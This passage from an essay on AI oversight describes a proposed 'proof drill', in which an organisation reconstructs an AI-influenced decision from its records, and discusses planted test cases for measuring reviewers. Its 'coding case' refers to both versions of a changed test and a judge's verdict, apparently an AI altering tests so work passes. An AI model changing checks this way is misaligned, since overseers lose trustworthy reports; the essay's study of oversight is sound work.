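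Despite this criticism, a reviewer who notices a serious fault still needs the authority to stop the system. But the criticism is a good reason to require results from a test like the one with 80 cases, as well as a description of the reviewer's duties.

Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a different test in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in March 2026. In a proof drill, an organisation picks one recent decision that an AI influenced and tries to reconstruct it from its records within a set time. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The resulting file has four parts:

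- **What happened:** the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times.
- **The system in force:** the model version, instructions and settings at the time, and who approved any important changes to them.
- **What the decision relied on:** the main inputs and where they came from.
- **Who was responsible:** the person in charge of review, the checks they made and any changes that followed.

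In the coding case, the file would contain the ticket, both versions of the test, the test results, the judge's verdict, and the reviewer's answers before and after she saw the advice. If the company could not establish which version of the judge produced the verdict, the drill would have revealed a gap to fix.

Bouzoukas does not report a trial of the idea. A drill also tests only the records, so a company could produce a complete file for a change that its reviewer should have rejected. Planted cases can measure how often reviewers approve such changes, and good records make it easier to find out why.
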